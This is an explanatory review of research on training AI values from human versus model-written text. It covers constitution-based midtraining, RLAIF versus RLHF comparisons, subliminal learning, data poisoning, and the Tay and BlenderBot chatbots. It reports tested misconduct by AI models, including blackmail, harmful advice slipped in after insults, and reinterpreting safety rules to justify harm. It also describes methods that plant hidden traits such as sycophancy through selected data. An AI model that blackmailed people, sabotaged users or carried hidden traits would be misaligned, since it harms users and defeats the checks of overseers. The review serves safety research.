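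In a separate set of experiments with documents, Kutasov and colleagues started with base models and gave them only a little ordinary conversation training, so the starting rates of misconduct were higher. Training on a large collection of documents about the constitution, plus stories about admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not involve blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. About 12,000 of them portrayed what the researchers call good mental health, with narration that showed the character setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

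The researchers do not know which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might be enough. The fiction about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* produced poor results, which is evidence against that possibility, but the models in that paper were much smaller and may have been unable to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes choices.

The stories may not need to feature AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 model-written stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and starts to slip harmful suggestions into friendly advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations when the user insulted it and in none when the user stayed polite. Further experiments found that an assistant picks up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive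 ones. This is encouraging for teaching through stories about kind people, but it also means that an assistant could pick up a helpful character's one bad habit, even if the habit appears in fewer than 2% of the stories.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could do harm, and that they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Their models also gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", so the training had not fully taught them to give Claude's views as their own.

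### Explaining values before giving examples

Example conversations often fit several different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of a small Llama model. They first trained one copy on documents saying that the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie because it valued affordable things, and the other on documents saying that it did so because it valued American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses this cheese preference. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

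They then used the same method, which they call MSM, to reduce the kind of misconduct seen in Anthropic's tests. Their documents explained why a model should not put its own survival first, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on these documents and then on example conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in the model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on example conversations that included the assistant's reasoning cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

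Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules and 2% when they explained the values behind the original rules.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this kind of training is easy to undo. In their fictional shipping business, a model can choose crews by following a charter or by taking the cheapest offer. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, it followed the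 charter only 13% of the time. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

The later examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, and the documents also had a limited effect on the other two. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues caution that leading developers may use better methods in private. Their results still suggest that documents about good values work best when later examples demonstrate those values consistently.

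### Compassion for animals

Most of these experiments involve values that developers already train for, which makes it hard to tell what the new text contributed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals partly because developers rarely train for it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 model-written documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as part of competent work. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Another model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

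The comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage also faded with further training. After 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were almost equal.

Although the documents never mentioned humans, models trained on them showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Kindness towards one group may therefore carry over to others, at least in a small model.

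The method raises a question about honesty, because the researchers' template produced documents in which an institution, chosen at random from a list of 50, had "confirmed" the benefits of concern for welfare. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to authority were especially effective. Anthropic, by contrast, told Claude not to invent facts about the world in its documents, because invented facts might teach a model to make things up. In a discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, one participant suggests that larger models might come to represent synthetic documents differently from what they learn from ordinary text. If so, documents that contradict what a model knows seem the most likely to fail.

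### Whether the values are still human

Someone who favors training on human text could reply that the values these methods teach still come from people, who wrote both the principles and the text that the teacher models learned from. In *Constitutional AI*, people also wrote 42,496 of the messages designed to provoke bad answers.

The cheese experiment supports this reply. The example conversations were the same for both models, so the difference in their values came from the documents, which expressed values the researchers had chosen. Step 6 of Anthropic's process also supports it, because Claude's advice became effective training text only after Claude revised it to fit the constitution.

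The drop in misconduct from 22% to about 1% is not enough to support the original proposal that models should learn from conversations with kind people, because a model wrote both sides of the training conversations. Some of the misconduct also seems to have come from human writing, since removing most discussion of AI from web text reduced bad choices in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The choice of teacher model also affects how well a student learns the values its developers intend. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three models. Training on the documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a compassion score of 47%, compared with 37% for Grok 4 Fast and 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A teacher may also pass on traits that no reader could detect in its text.

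A kind and thoughtful person could therefore have more influence by helping to write a constitution than by talking to a model. Anthropic used its constitution to generate more than 300 million tokens of training documents, far more than a group of volunteers could write. This process would spread any mistakes in the constitution just as widely.

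## Direct comparisons of human and model sources

A model can learn values from text that another model wrote, but it might learn better ones from people. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only whether people or a model produced the training data. Researchers have come close to that with ratings of answers, but comparisons of human and model writing are rarer and harder to interpret.

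### Human and model raters

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and model raters in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took pairs of answers in which people had already marked the better one and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, judge the same pairs. They trained one scoring model on the people's choices and another on PaLM's, then used each to train a copy of the same small model by reinforcement learning. People then judged the trained models' answers.

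| Measure | Trained on human ratings | Trained on model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

People liked the two trained models about equally when comparing them directly. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have made judges prefer them. Adjusting for length cut their win rates on summaries to 61% and 59%, but did not shrink the gap in harmlessness.

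That gap is odd, because the scoring model trained on human choices predicted other human choices about harmlessness slightly better (72% against 70%). The people choosing may have been rewarding something besides harmlessness, such as a fuller answer.

People are also inconsistent; two people agreed on the better summary 73–77% of the time. PaLM 2 L agreed with people 78% of the time, but only on pairs where people had a clear preference, which inflates the figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on preference training don't report agreement between raters. Lee and colleagues estimate that a comparison costs about $0.06 from the model and $0.67 from a person.

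A model's win rate can rise while fewer of its answers are satisfactory. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that after basic training on model ratings, people preferred the new model's answers more often, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. A hybrid method with more reliable ratings for some kinds of request raised that share by 2.08%.

### Mixing the two

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and of model feedback as biased but not very noisy. Collecting more ratings averages out noise but not bias. According to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026), model raters tend to favor longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models like themselves.

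Adding some human ratings to a large set of model ratings does not generally correct the model's bias, and Lee and colleagues saw no gain from combining the two. Xia and colleagues have the model rate the same pairs that people rated, estimate its bias from the difference between the two sets of ratings, and subtract that estimate during training.

If there are only a few human ratings, though, the estimate of the bias will itself be noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out how much of the correction to apply. When model ratings are plentiful, the best fraction is

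*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

where *B* is the bias that the model's ratings introduce into a training step, *S* is the noise in the human ratings that the model's ratings cannot account for, and *n* is the number of human ratings. Suppose *B*² is 1 and *S* is 100. With 10 human ratings, *a* is about 0.09, so the developer should mostly trust the model despite its bias. With 1,000, *a* is about 0.91, and the human ratings should largely decide.

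It also matters which answers people rate. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a scoring model on its labels. They then used human labels for some of the pairs where the scoring model disagreed with the label or gave both answers similar scores. They repeated this several times, until they had used human labels for 6–7% of the data.

On a set of assistant conversations, a model trained on the result beat the starting model 58.1% of the time. The win rate was 55.7% with human labels throughout, 52.5% with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples, and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures partly reflect a model's preferences. They still suggest that a small group of careful people could have a large influence by rating the cases that are difficult for a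 model. None of these studies chose raters for their kindness.

### Human and model authors

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) make the closest comparison of human and model authors in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They used Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people, and had models answer the same questions. They fine-tuned copies of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models on the human answers, on answers from a single Llama model, or on a mixture of answers from four models.

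They measured safety by sending the fine-tuned models harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. A judge model rated how harmful and how well written each answer was. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Source of the fine-tuning answers | Seriously harmful answers, plain requests | Seriously harmful answers, with jailbreaks | Writing quality, plain requests (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
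| No fine-tuning | 1% | 38% | 4.95 |
| The same Llama model | 4% | 66% | 4.92 |
| Four small models | 2% | 59% | 4.93 |
| People | 47% | 54% | 2.79 |

On plain requests, models gave far more harmful answers after training on human text than after training on model text. This was also true of the larger model, which gave seriously harmful answers 24% of the time after training on human text and 2–8% of the time after training on model text.

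Both Llama models had already been through safety training, so the experiment measured how much of its effect they lost. The loss doesn't show that the people who wrote Dolly were unkind. Training a model on its own answers changes it little. Human answers differ much more from what the model would have written, and Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that the larger adjustment may have overwritten the tendency to refuse. A base model has no such tendency to lose, so the result might be quite different.

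The quality scores also call for some caution because the judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, may have favored model-written text. When the researchers had it choose between news summaries by people and by models, it almost never chose the human one. But some of the decline was real. When asked how to steal from an office, the small model trained on human text listed 52 nearly identical suggestions.

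When trained on human text, both the small and the large model used more varied wording within each answer than copies trained on a single model's text. Only the large model also varied more from one answer to another, and training it on a mixture of text from four large models increased that variety just as much.

Fine-tuning on human text also changed how the models judged other writing. The small model preferred human summaries about 5% of the time before fine-tuning and about 51% afterward. Schaffelder and Gatt describe this as removing its bias. However, the fine-tuned model chose every source about half the time, which we would also expect from a model that could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones.

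*Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) compared crowdsourced and model-written training data for a program that answers questions about products. Training on the model-written data could make the program more factually accurate, possibly because the model-written answers kept closely to the product information supplied with each question, while the crowdsourced answers were less consistent. The human-written questions were also more varied, so the two datasets differed in more than who wrote the answers.

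People may contribute more by asking questions than by answering them. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compared requests from real chatbot users with requests invented by a model, using the same model to answer both. With 49,052 examples of each, a Llama model scored 6.20 out of 10 on a conversation test when trained on the human requests and 5.61 when trained on the invented ones. With 200,000 examples and a different answering model, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Real users probably ask for things that a model would not invent. This gives some support for involving people in conversations, but the test measured helpfulness, not values.

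### A dataset written by volunteers

OpenAssistant comes closest to a large public attempt at the original proposal. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 ratings. Some volunteers played the user and others the assistant. The guidelines asked for assistant replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and alert to danger. Other volunteers ranked the replies, and moderators looked for abuse using a "Trollboard" that listed the most heavily criticized contributors.

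The project asked volunteers to write kindly but did not select them for kindness. A small number of very active volunteers wrote much of the text. Of the contributors who described themselves, 89% were male, and their median age was 26. The dataset also includes 8,576 messages labelled as synthetic, and Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools without saying so.

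Training on the conversations had little effect on the models' general knowledge and reasoning. One model, Pythia, stayed at 60.3 on a standard set of tests, and another, Falcon, rose from 72.3 to 74.0. Users reported that the models sounded less robotic than commercial ones. Köpf and colleagues did not train a matching model on machine-written replies to the same messages, so we cannot tell whether these results depended on volunteers writing the replies.

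The Falcon results also show that a model can be much less capable than its pleasant manner suggests. The version trained only on the best-ranked conversations scored 1192 in a rating of chatbots, above ChatGPT's 1110. On a separate set of tasks, it scored 0.26 and ChatGPT scored 0.87.

### Copying a stronger model

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found a similar gap in models trained to imitate systems such as ChatGPT. These models learned the stronger model's style and persona and followed instructions better, but they improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowdworkers comparing the answers had trouble noticing the difference.

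Later results mostly fit this. Ma and colleagues trained small models on answers from a much larger Llama model. The small models did better than others trained on older chatbot answers, but not as well as the Llama model. When the researchers repeated the process in Japanese, the small models learned to follow Japanese instructions and answer science questions, but were still weak on questions about Japanese culture. The gains in accuracy on product questions are not really an exception, because that program could read the facts it needed.

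Training a model to imitate examples could therefore give it a kind persona, but would do less to give it the knowledge it needs to give good advice, whether a doctor or a larger model wrote the examples.

### Why the comparisons mislead

In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the models' answers averaged 243 tokens and the human answers 79. If people or model judges prefer the model trained on the longer answers, they may simply like length. Shortening the model answers would not be enough to make the comparison fair, because human and model answers also differ in:

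- **Polish.** Model answers tend to be tidy and well organized. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes an experiment in which models rewrote human text from the web before another model trained on it. Rewriting by a smaller or less well-trained model led to worse results, although the original text came from people in every case.
- **Topic.** People and models ask about different things when left to choose, as the product questions showed.
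- **Errors.** A hurried crowdworker may make more factual mistakes than a strong model, and a weak model may make more than a careful expert.

A model judge can also bias the comparison. *HREF* (2024) reports that model answers resemble each other in style more than they resemble human ones, and warns that model judges may overlook qualities that people value in human writing, including correctness.

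The mistake can also favor human writing. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training data in which every human-written passage counted as "good" and every model-written one as "bad". Training on this data improved results most on tests that also contained model-written text. The model may have learned partly to recognize machine writing, which does not help it tell a cruel human answer from a considerate model-written one.

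### An experiment with four groups

No published study appears to vary both whether the author is a person or a model and how kind the author is. The original proposal needs such a study, which would compare answers from four sources: people chosen for their kindness, ordinary people, a model instructed to be kind, and the same model without that instruction.

The researchers would choose the kind people by how they treat others, perhaps using reports from colleagues and neighbours, not by how warmly they write. Each group would answer the same 2,000 questions about everyday problems, such as a dispute with a landlord or a failed exam. The groups would need many human authors so that one unusual person could not determine the result. The writing model should come from a different family than the model being trained, since a model changes little when it trains on answers like its own.

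An editor would then bring all the answers to a similar length and correct factual errors. Editing could remove some of what makes an answer kind, such as an extra question about how someone is coping, so the researchers should run the experiment on both the edited and the original answers.

Researchers would fine-tune several copies of one base model on each training set and test them on subjects that the training questions had not covered. For example, a tester might be upset and mistaken about a medicine, or the model might have to handle a company's email and find a chance to conceal its own error. People who did not know which model was which would judge the models' behavior.

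Suppose harmful conduct occurs in 20% of tests after training on either ordinary people's answers or the neutral model's. If the rate is 10% for both kind people and the kind model, kindness in the text reduces harmful conduct equally whether a person or a model wrote it. If the rate is 5% for kind people and 15% for the kind model, kind people supply something that the model's imitation lacks. The difference between the two improvements measures this advantage. It is zero in the first case and (20 − 5) − (20 − 15) = 10 percentage points in the second.

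The experiment would not need a large developer's budget. Forty people writing 50 answers each would produce enough text for one of the human groups. Solaiman and Dennison changed GPT-3's behavior with only 80 answers.

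## Experiments on traits that pass from one model to another through data

Experiments on an effect called subliminal learning show that some models can pick up bad traits even from text that looks harmless. Developers who train on model-written text commonly screen it first and remove anything false, cruel or dangerous, but this doesn't prevent a trait from passing through text that shows no sign of it.

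### A preference for owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and Nature published the work in April 2026. They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. A filter discarded every reply that did not fit a strict format, so only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the instruction about owls.

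This student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favorite, did so 12% of the time, so training on lists of numbers alone doesn't explain the preference. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with other animals, trees, and teachers that wrote code.

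The researchers also used misaligned teachers, including one that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data, as Scientific American reports, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The misaligned teacher's students still became misaligned, unlike those of the aligned control teachers. One student told a user who had had enough of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article.

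Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, compared the effect to a class in underwater basket weaving where the professor talks only about baskets, yet some of the students come out with the professor's gambling addiction.

### Teachers and students with the same origin

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, changed the preferences of other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both were developed from the same partly trained model. The results suggest that the numbers contain statistical patterns that affect only closely related models, rather than a coded message about owls, which any capable model might have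 learned.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Suppose that a teacher and a student start with the same weights (another name for a model's parameters). Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S the change when the student takes one small training step towards imitating the teacher's output. Then, whatever the output is about,

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

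The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. If the total is positive, the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, and so has become a little more like the teacher in the trait itself.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. The model's liking for owls equals *a*, and the number it writes equals *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *a* to 1, so it also writes a higher number. Training the student to write a higher number raises both its *a* and its *b*, say by 0.1 each, because both weights add to the number. The student now likes owls slightly more, although it has seen only numbers. Here Δ_T is (1, 0), Δ_S is (0.1, 0.1), and the total is 0.1.

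In an unrelated model, liking for owls might equal −*a*, so the same training would reduce it. If the liking instead depended on a third weight that had no effect on numbers, the training would not change it.

In an online discussion of their post, Cloud and colleagues explained that the theorem covers only single steps of training, and only students that learn from all the probabilities a teacher assigns rather than from a filtered sample of its text. One reader objected that the theorem only rules out movement away from the teacher, and so does not explain why the effect is so large. One of the researchers replied that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone.

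Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the theorem's account still holds over many steps. They used a small image model with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights and was trained only on random noise, to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then classified about 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

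About 78% of the student's training steps also improved its digit reading, though each did so only very slightly. When the researchers removed the part of each step that improved digit reading, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well but read only 10% of digits correctly. This is strong evidence that the effect comes from many small improvements adding up, at least in a simple network.

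### What carries the trait

In language models, according to one account, the signal lies in a few places in the data where a teacher that loved owls would write a different number from a teacher that loved cats. Hiding those places from the student mostly stops the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the signal changes the student. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift the model's behavior, for example towards talking about cats. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats has much the same effect on a model as adding a steering vector. The vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar vector.

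To test this, they cancelled the vector while an instructed teacher wrote its numbers, which removed nearly all of the effect on students. Adding the vector to a teacher without instructions produced the effect. Their account also helps predict which traits will pass. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original model's stated favorite animal, and students did not acquire those preferences.

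### How reliable the effect is

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently reproduced the main result in two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B. They also tested preferences for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Preferences also passed through chess moves, though less strongly than through numbers. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect, and the researchers do not know why.

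The transfer is also imprecise. Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a preference for one color can spread to similar colors, sometimes more strongly than to the teacher's preferred color. Cloud and colleagues tried to pass on a desire for wealth and failed.

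Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile and results from one training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

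The transfer also depended on the opening instruction. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with an opening instruction telling the student that it was ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, as many as 98% of the student's answers named a wolf. With no opening instruction, 13% did, close to the original model's 9%. A trait acquired this way may therefore appear less often in ordinary use, but it may also go unnoticed if safety tests use a different opening instruction from the training data.

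Later work shows that LoRA is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model called Pythia by training all of its weights. The finding that the effect depends on context has held up better, and this dependence makes large accidental transfers less likely than the owl figures suggest.

### Transfer between unrelated models

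Tang and colleagues also found that the teacher and student do not need to share their starting weights. They trained thousands of students under many settings and measured the share that had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student. Chance alone would rarely have produced a share above 5%.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
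|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability the student assigns to the animal's name. Transfer between unrelated models is therefore real but usually tiny. In the strongest cases, the student had often been trained for so long that its general language ability got worse.

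Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this effect probably came from animal names, to which the teacher gave extra probability even where none appeared in the text. Removing those names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect, but screening the text would not have removed them.

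Hidden effects can also come from the choice of examples. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way to plant a trait by selecting examples from an ordinary preference dataset. A model scores each pair of replies with and without an instruction, such as one to be extremely sycophantic. The method keeps the pairs where the instruction most increases the model's preference for the reply already marked as better. Models trained on these pairs acquire the trait, even when their design differs from the scoring model's.

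This is relevant to anyone who collects text from kind people and has a model pick the best of it. The model's selection could favor a trait that nobody intended, even if every sentence is considerate and written by a person.

### Screening the data

Reading the data does not reliably reveal a hidden trait. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and asked models to look for signs of the trait, but neither method worked. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those generated by a neutral one. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

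*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that training data could pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that adding clean data does not always weaken the effect of bad data.

Methods that examine how data affects a model are more promising than reading the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an automatic search that recovers written descriptions of hidden traits, including traits planted by data selection. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) shows that animal preferences can pass between models through eight new kinds of task, and reports a method that can identify and block the transfer without harming the student model's performance on the task. Neither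 method guarantees that a dataset is free of hidden traits.

A developer can also check which model wrote the text. A teacher that behaves well in thorough tests is safer than one whose text merely looks clean, and a teacher from another model family usually passes on less. But developers often train a new model on text from an earlier version of it. Cloud and colleagues warn that misalignment at any point in development could reach later versions in this way.

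Human-written text has an advantage here because a person does not share starting weights with a model, so the theorem does not apply. These experiments also do not show that a cruel person's writing on unrelated subjects can make a model cruel. Human text can still teach bad attitudes through its content, but a careful reader has a better chance of finding those.

### Whether kindness could pass the same way

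The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones, so a kind teacher model should make a closely related student slightly kinder, even if the teacher writes only about algebra. Lecture notes from MIT describe such hidden effects as strengthening tendencies that a model already has. It is plausible that kindness could be strengthened this way, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing can already act kindly.

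Most of the evidence, however, concerns traits much simpler than kindness. It is unclear whether even the owl students like owls. A reader who repeated the experiment found that the student also became more likely to name the owl as its *least* favorite animal, though it still did so only about 1% of the time. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies of preferences cannot show whether a student acquires the teacher's attitude or only the concept. If only the concept passes, a student might think about kindness more often without becoming kinder. The experiments with misaligned teachers are better evidence that conduct can also pass from teacher to student.

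Anthropic's work on Claude provides a rough check on how much values pass through data in hidden ways. Kutasov and colleagues found that advice Claude wrote under an instruction to follow its constitution did little good as training text until Claude had also revised it against the constitution. If the teacher and student were closely related, a hidden transfer of good values should have occurred even without the revision, so any such transfer was small and mattered far less than what the advice said.

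## What happened when systems learned from real users

Companies have trained chatbots on conversations with the public for years, and some have published their findings. These findings show how people treat a chatbot and what they reward it for. They don't directly test the proposal to train AI on conversations with kind people, because none of these companies chose users for their kindness.

### Tay

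Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating offensive messages, and it later produced its own. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*.

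Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed Tay's offensive tweets on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. It did not describe the vulnerability, so it is unclear how much Tay learned from its attackers. A program that repeats what people tell it will repeat abuse without any training. The offensive tweets that Tay composed itself are better evidence of learning, but they could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build it.

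Microsoft had filtered Tay's material and tested the chatbot with varied groups of users, who evidently did not attack it the way people on Twitter did. Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users and no comparable scandal. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that some reports called XiaoIce "nicer" or "kinder". Kinder users may partly explain the difference, but the two chatbots also ran in different countries and on different platforms.

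### Helpers and trolls

Meta expected some hostility when it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as rudeness (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Meta collected the conversations and planned to train later versions on them in large batches, instead of training the chatbot while people talked to it. This left time to remove hostile material.

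Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, worked out how to discount hostile users, or trolls. They studied a simple task in which users label messages as safe or unsafe and a program learns from the labels. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, train a program on the others and have it predict the missing labels.
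2. Compare each user's labels with the predictions.
3. Discard everything from users who disagree with the predictions too often.
4. Discard any remaining labels that disagree, then train the final program on the rest.

A gentler method gives each message a score of

*αf* + (1 − *α*)*g*

where *f* is how well the message's label fits the prediction, *g* is the average fit of the same user's other messages, and *α* sets the balance between them. If *α* is 0.5, a message with a fit of 0.9 scores 0.9 when it comes from a user who averages 0.9, but only 0.6 when it comes from one who averages 0.3. The method discards messages with low scores.

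The main test used real messages assigned to simulated users. Half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The table shows how often the final program was wrong.

| Method | No trolls | Half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% |
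| Discard all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% |

None of the methods helped against trolls who sent only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe, and most made the results worse. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, considering a user's other messages did help identify bad ones.

These methods measure whether a user agrees with the general pattern of labels, not whether the user is kind. In the main test, about 60% of the labels were still correct, so the pattern was mostly right. If most users shared a prejudice, the same methods could discard the few who objected to it.

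In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then trained an improved chatbot on the real conversations. About 30% of participants had been hostile or sent toxic messages. Crowdworkers rated 83% of the chatbot's messages as good, but only 66% of the users'. They judged 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, compared with 10.3% of the users'.

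The researchers tried several ways of using this material on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version. Before the new training, a scoring model rated 83.3% of its replies as good. Adding all the users' messages to the training text lowered this to 79.0%, and adding all the chatbot's own messages instead raised it to 84.2%. Sorting the chatbot's messages into good and bad, then training towards the good ones and away from the bad, raised it to 90.4%. Rudeness may explain only part of the drop caused by the users' messages, since users mostly say different things from what a chatbot should say.

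For the full-sized chatbot, the researchers also discarded good replies from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%.

Training on the sorted messages improved the small model's conversation, but it did not make the model safer with hostile users. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of its replies were safe before the training and 59.8% afterward. The researchers then added examples in which the chatbot answered an unsafe message by calling the subject sensitive and suggesting another, which raised the figure to more than 99%. The researchers designed the replies that made the chatbot safer, and the users' messages showed where it needed them.

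The setting also affected how people behaved. A small advertised trial before the launch and the press coverage drew far fewer hostile conversations. Most users also behaved well in LIGHT, an earlier fantasy game that asked players to act as a character and scored their acting. A developer who wants considerate users might therefore have more success by designing a better setting than by screening people.

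### Friendly users and flattery

Trolls are fairly easy to discount because their labels differ from most other people's, but approval of flattery is harder to filter out because many sincere users give it.

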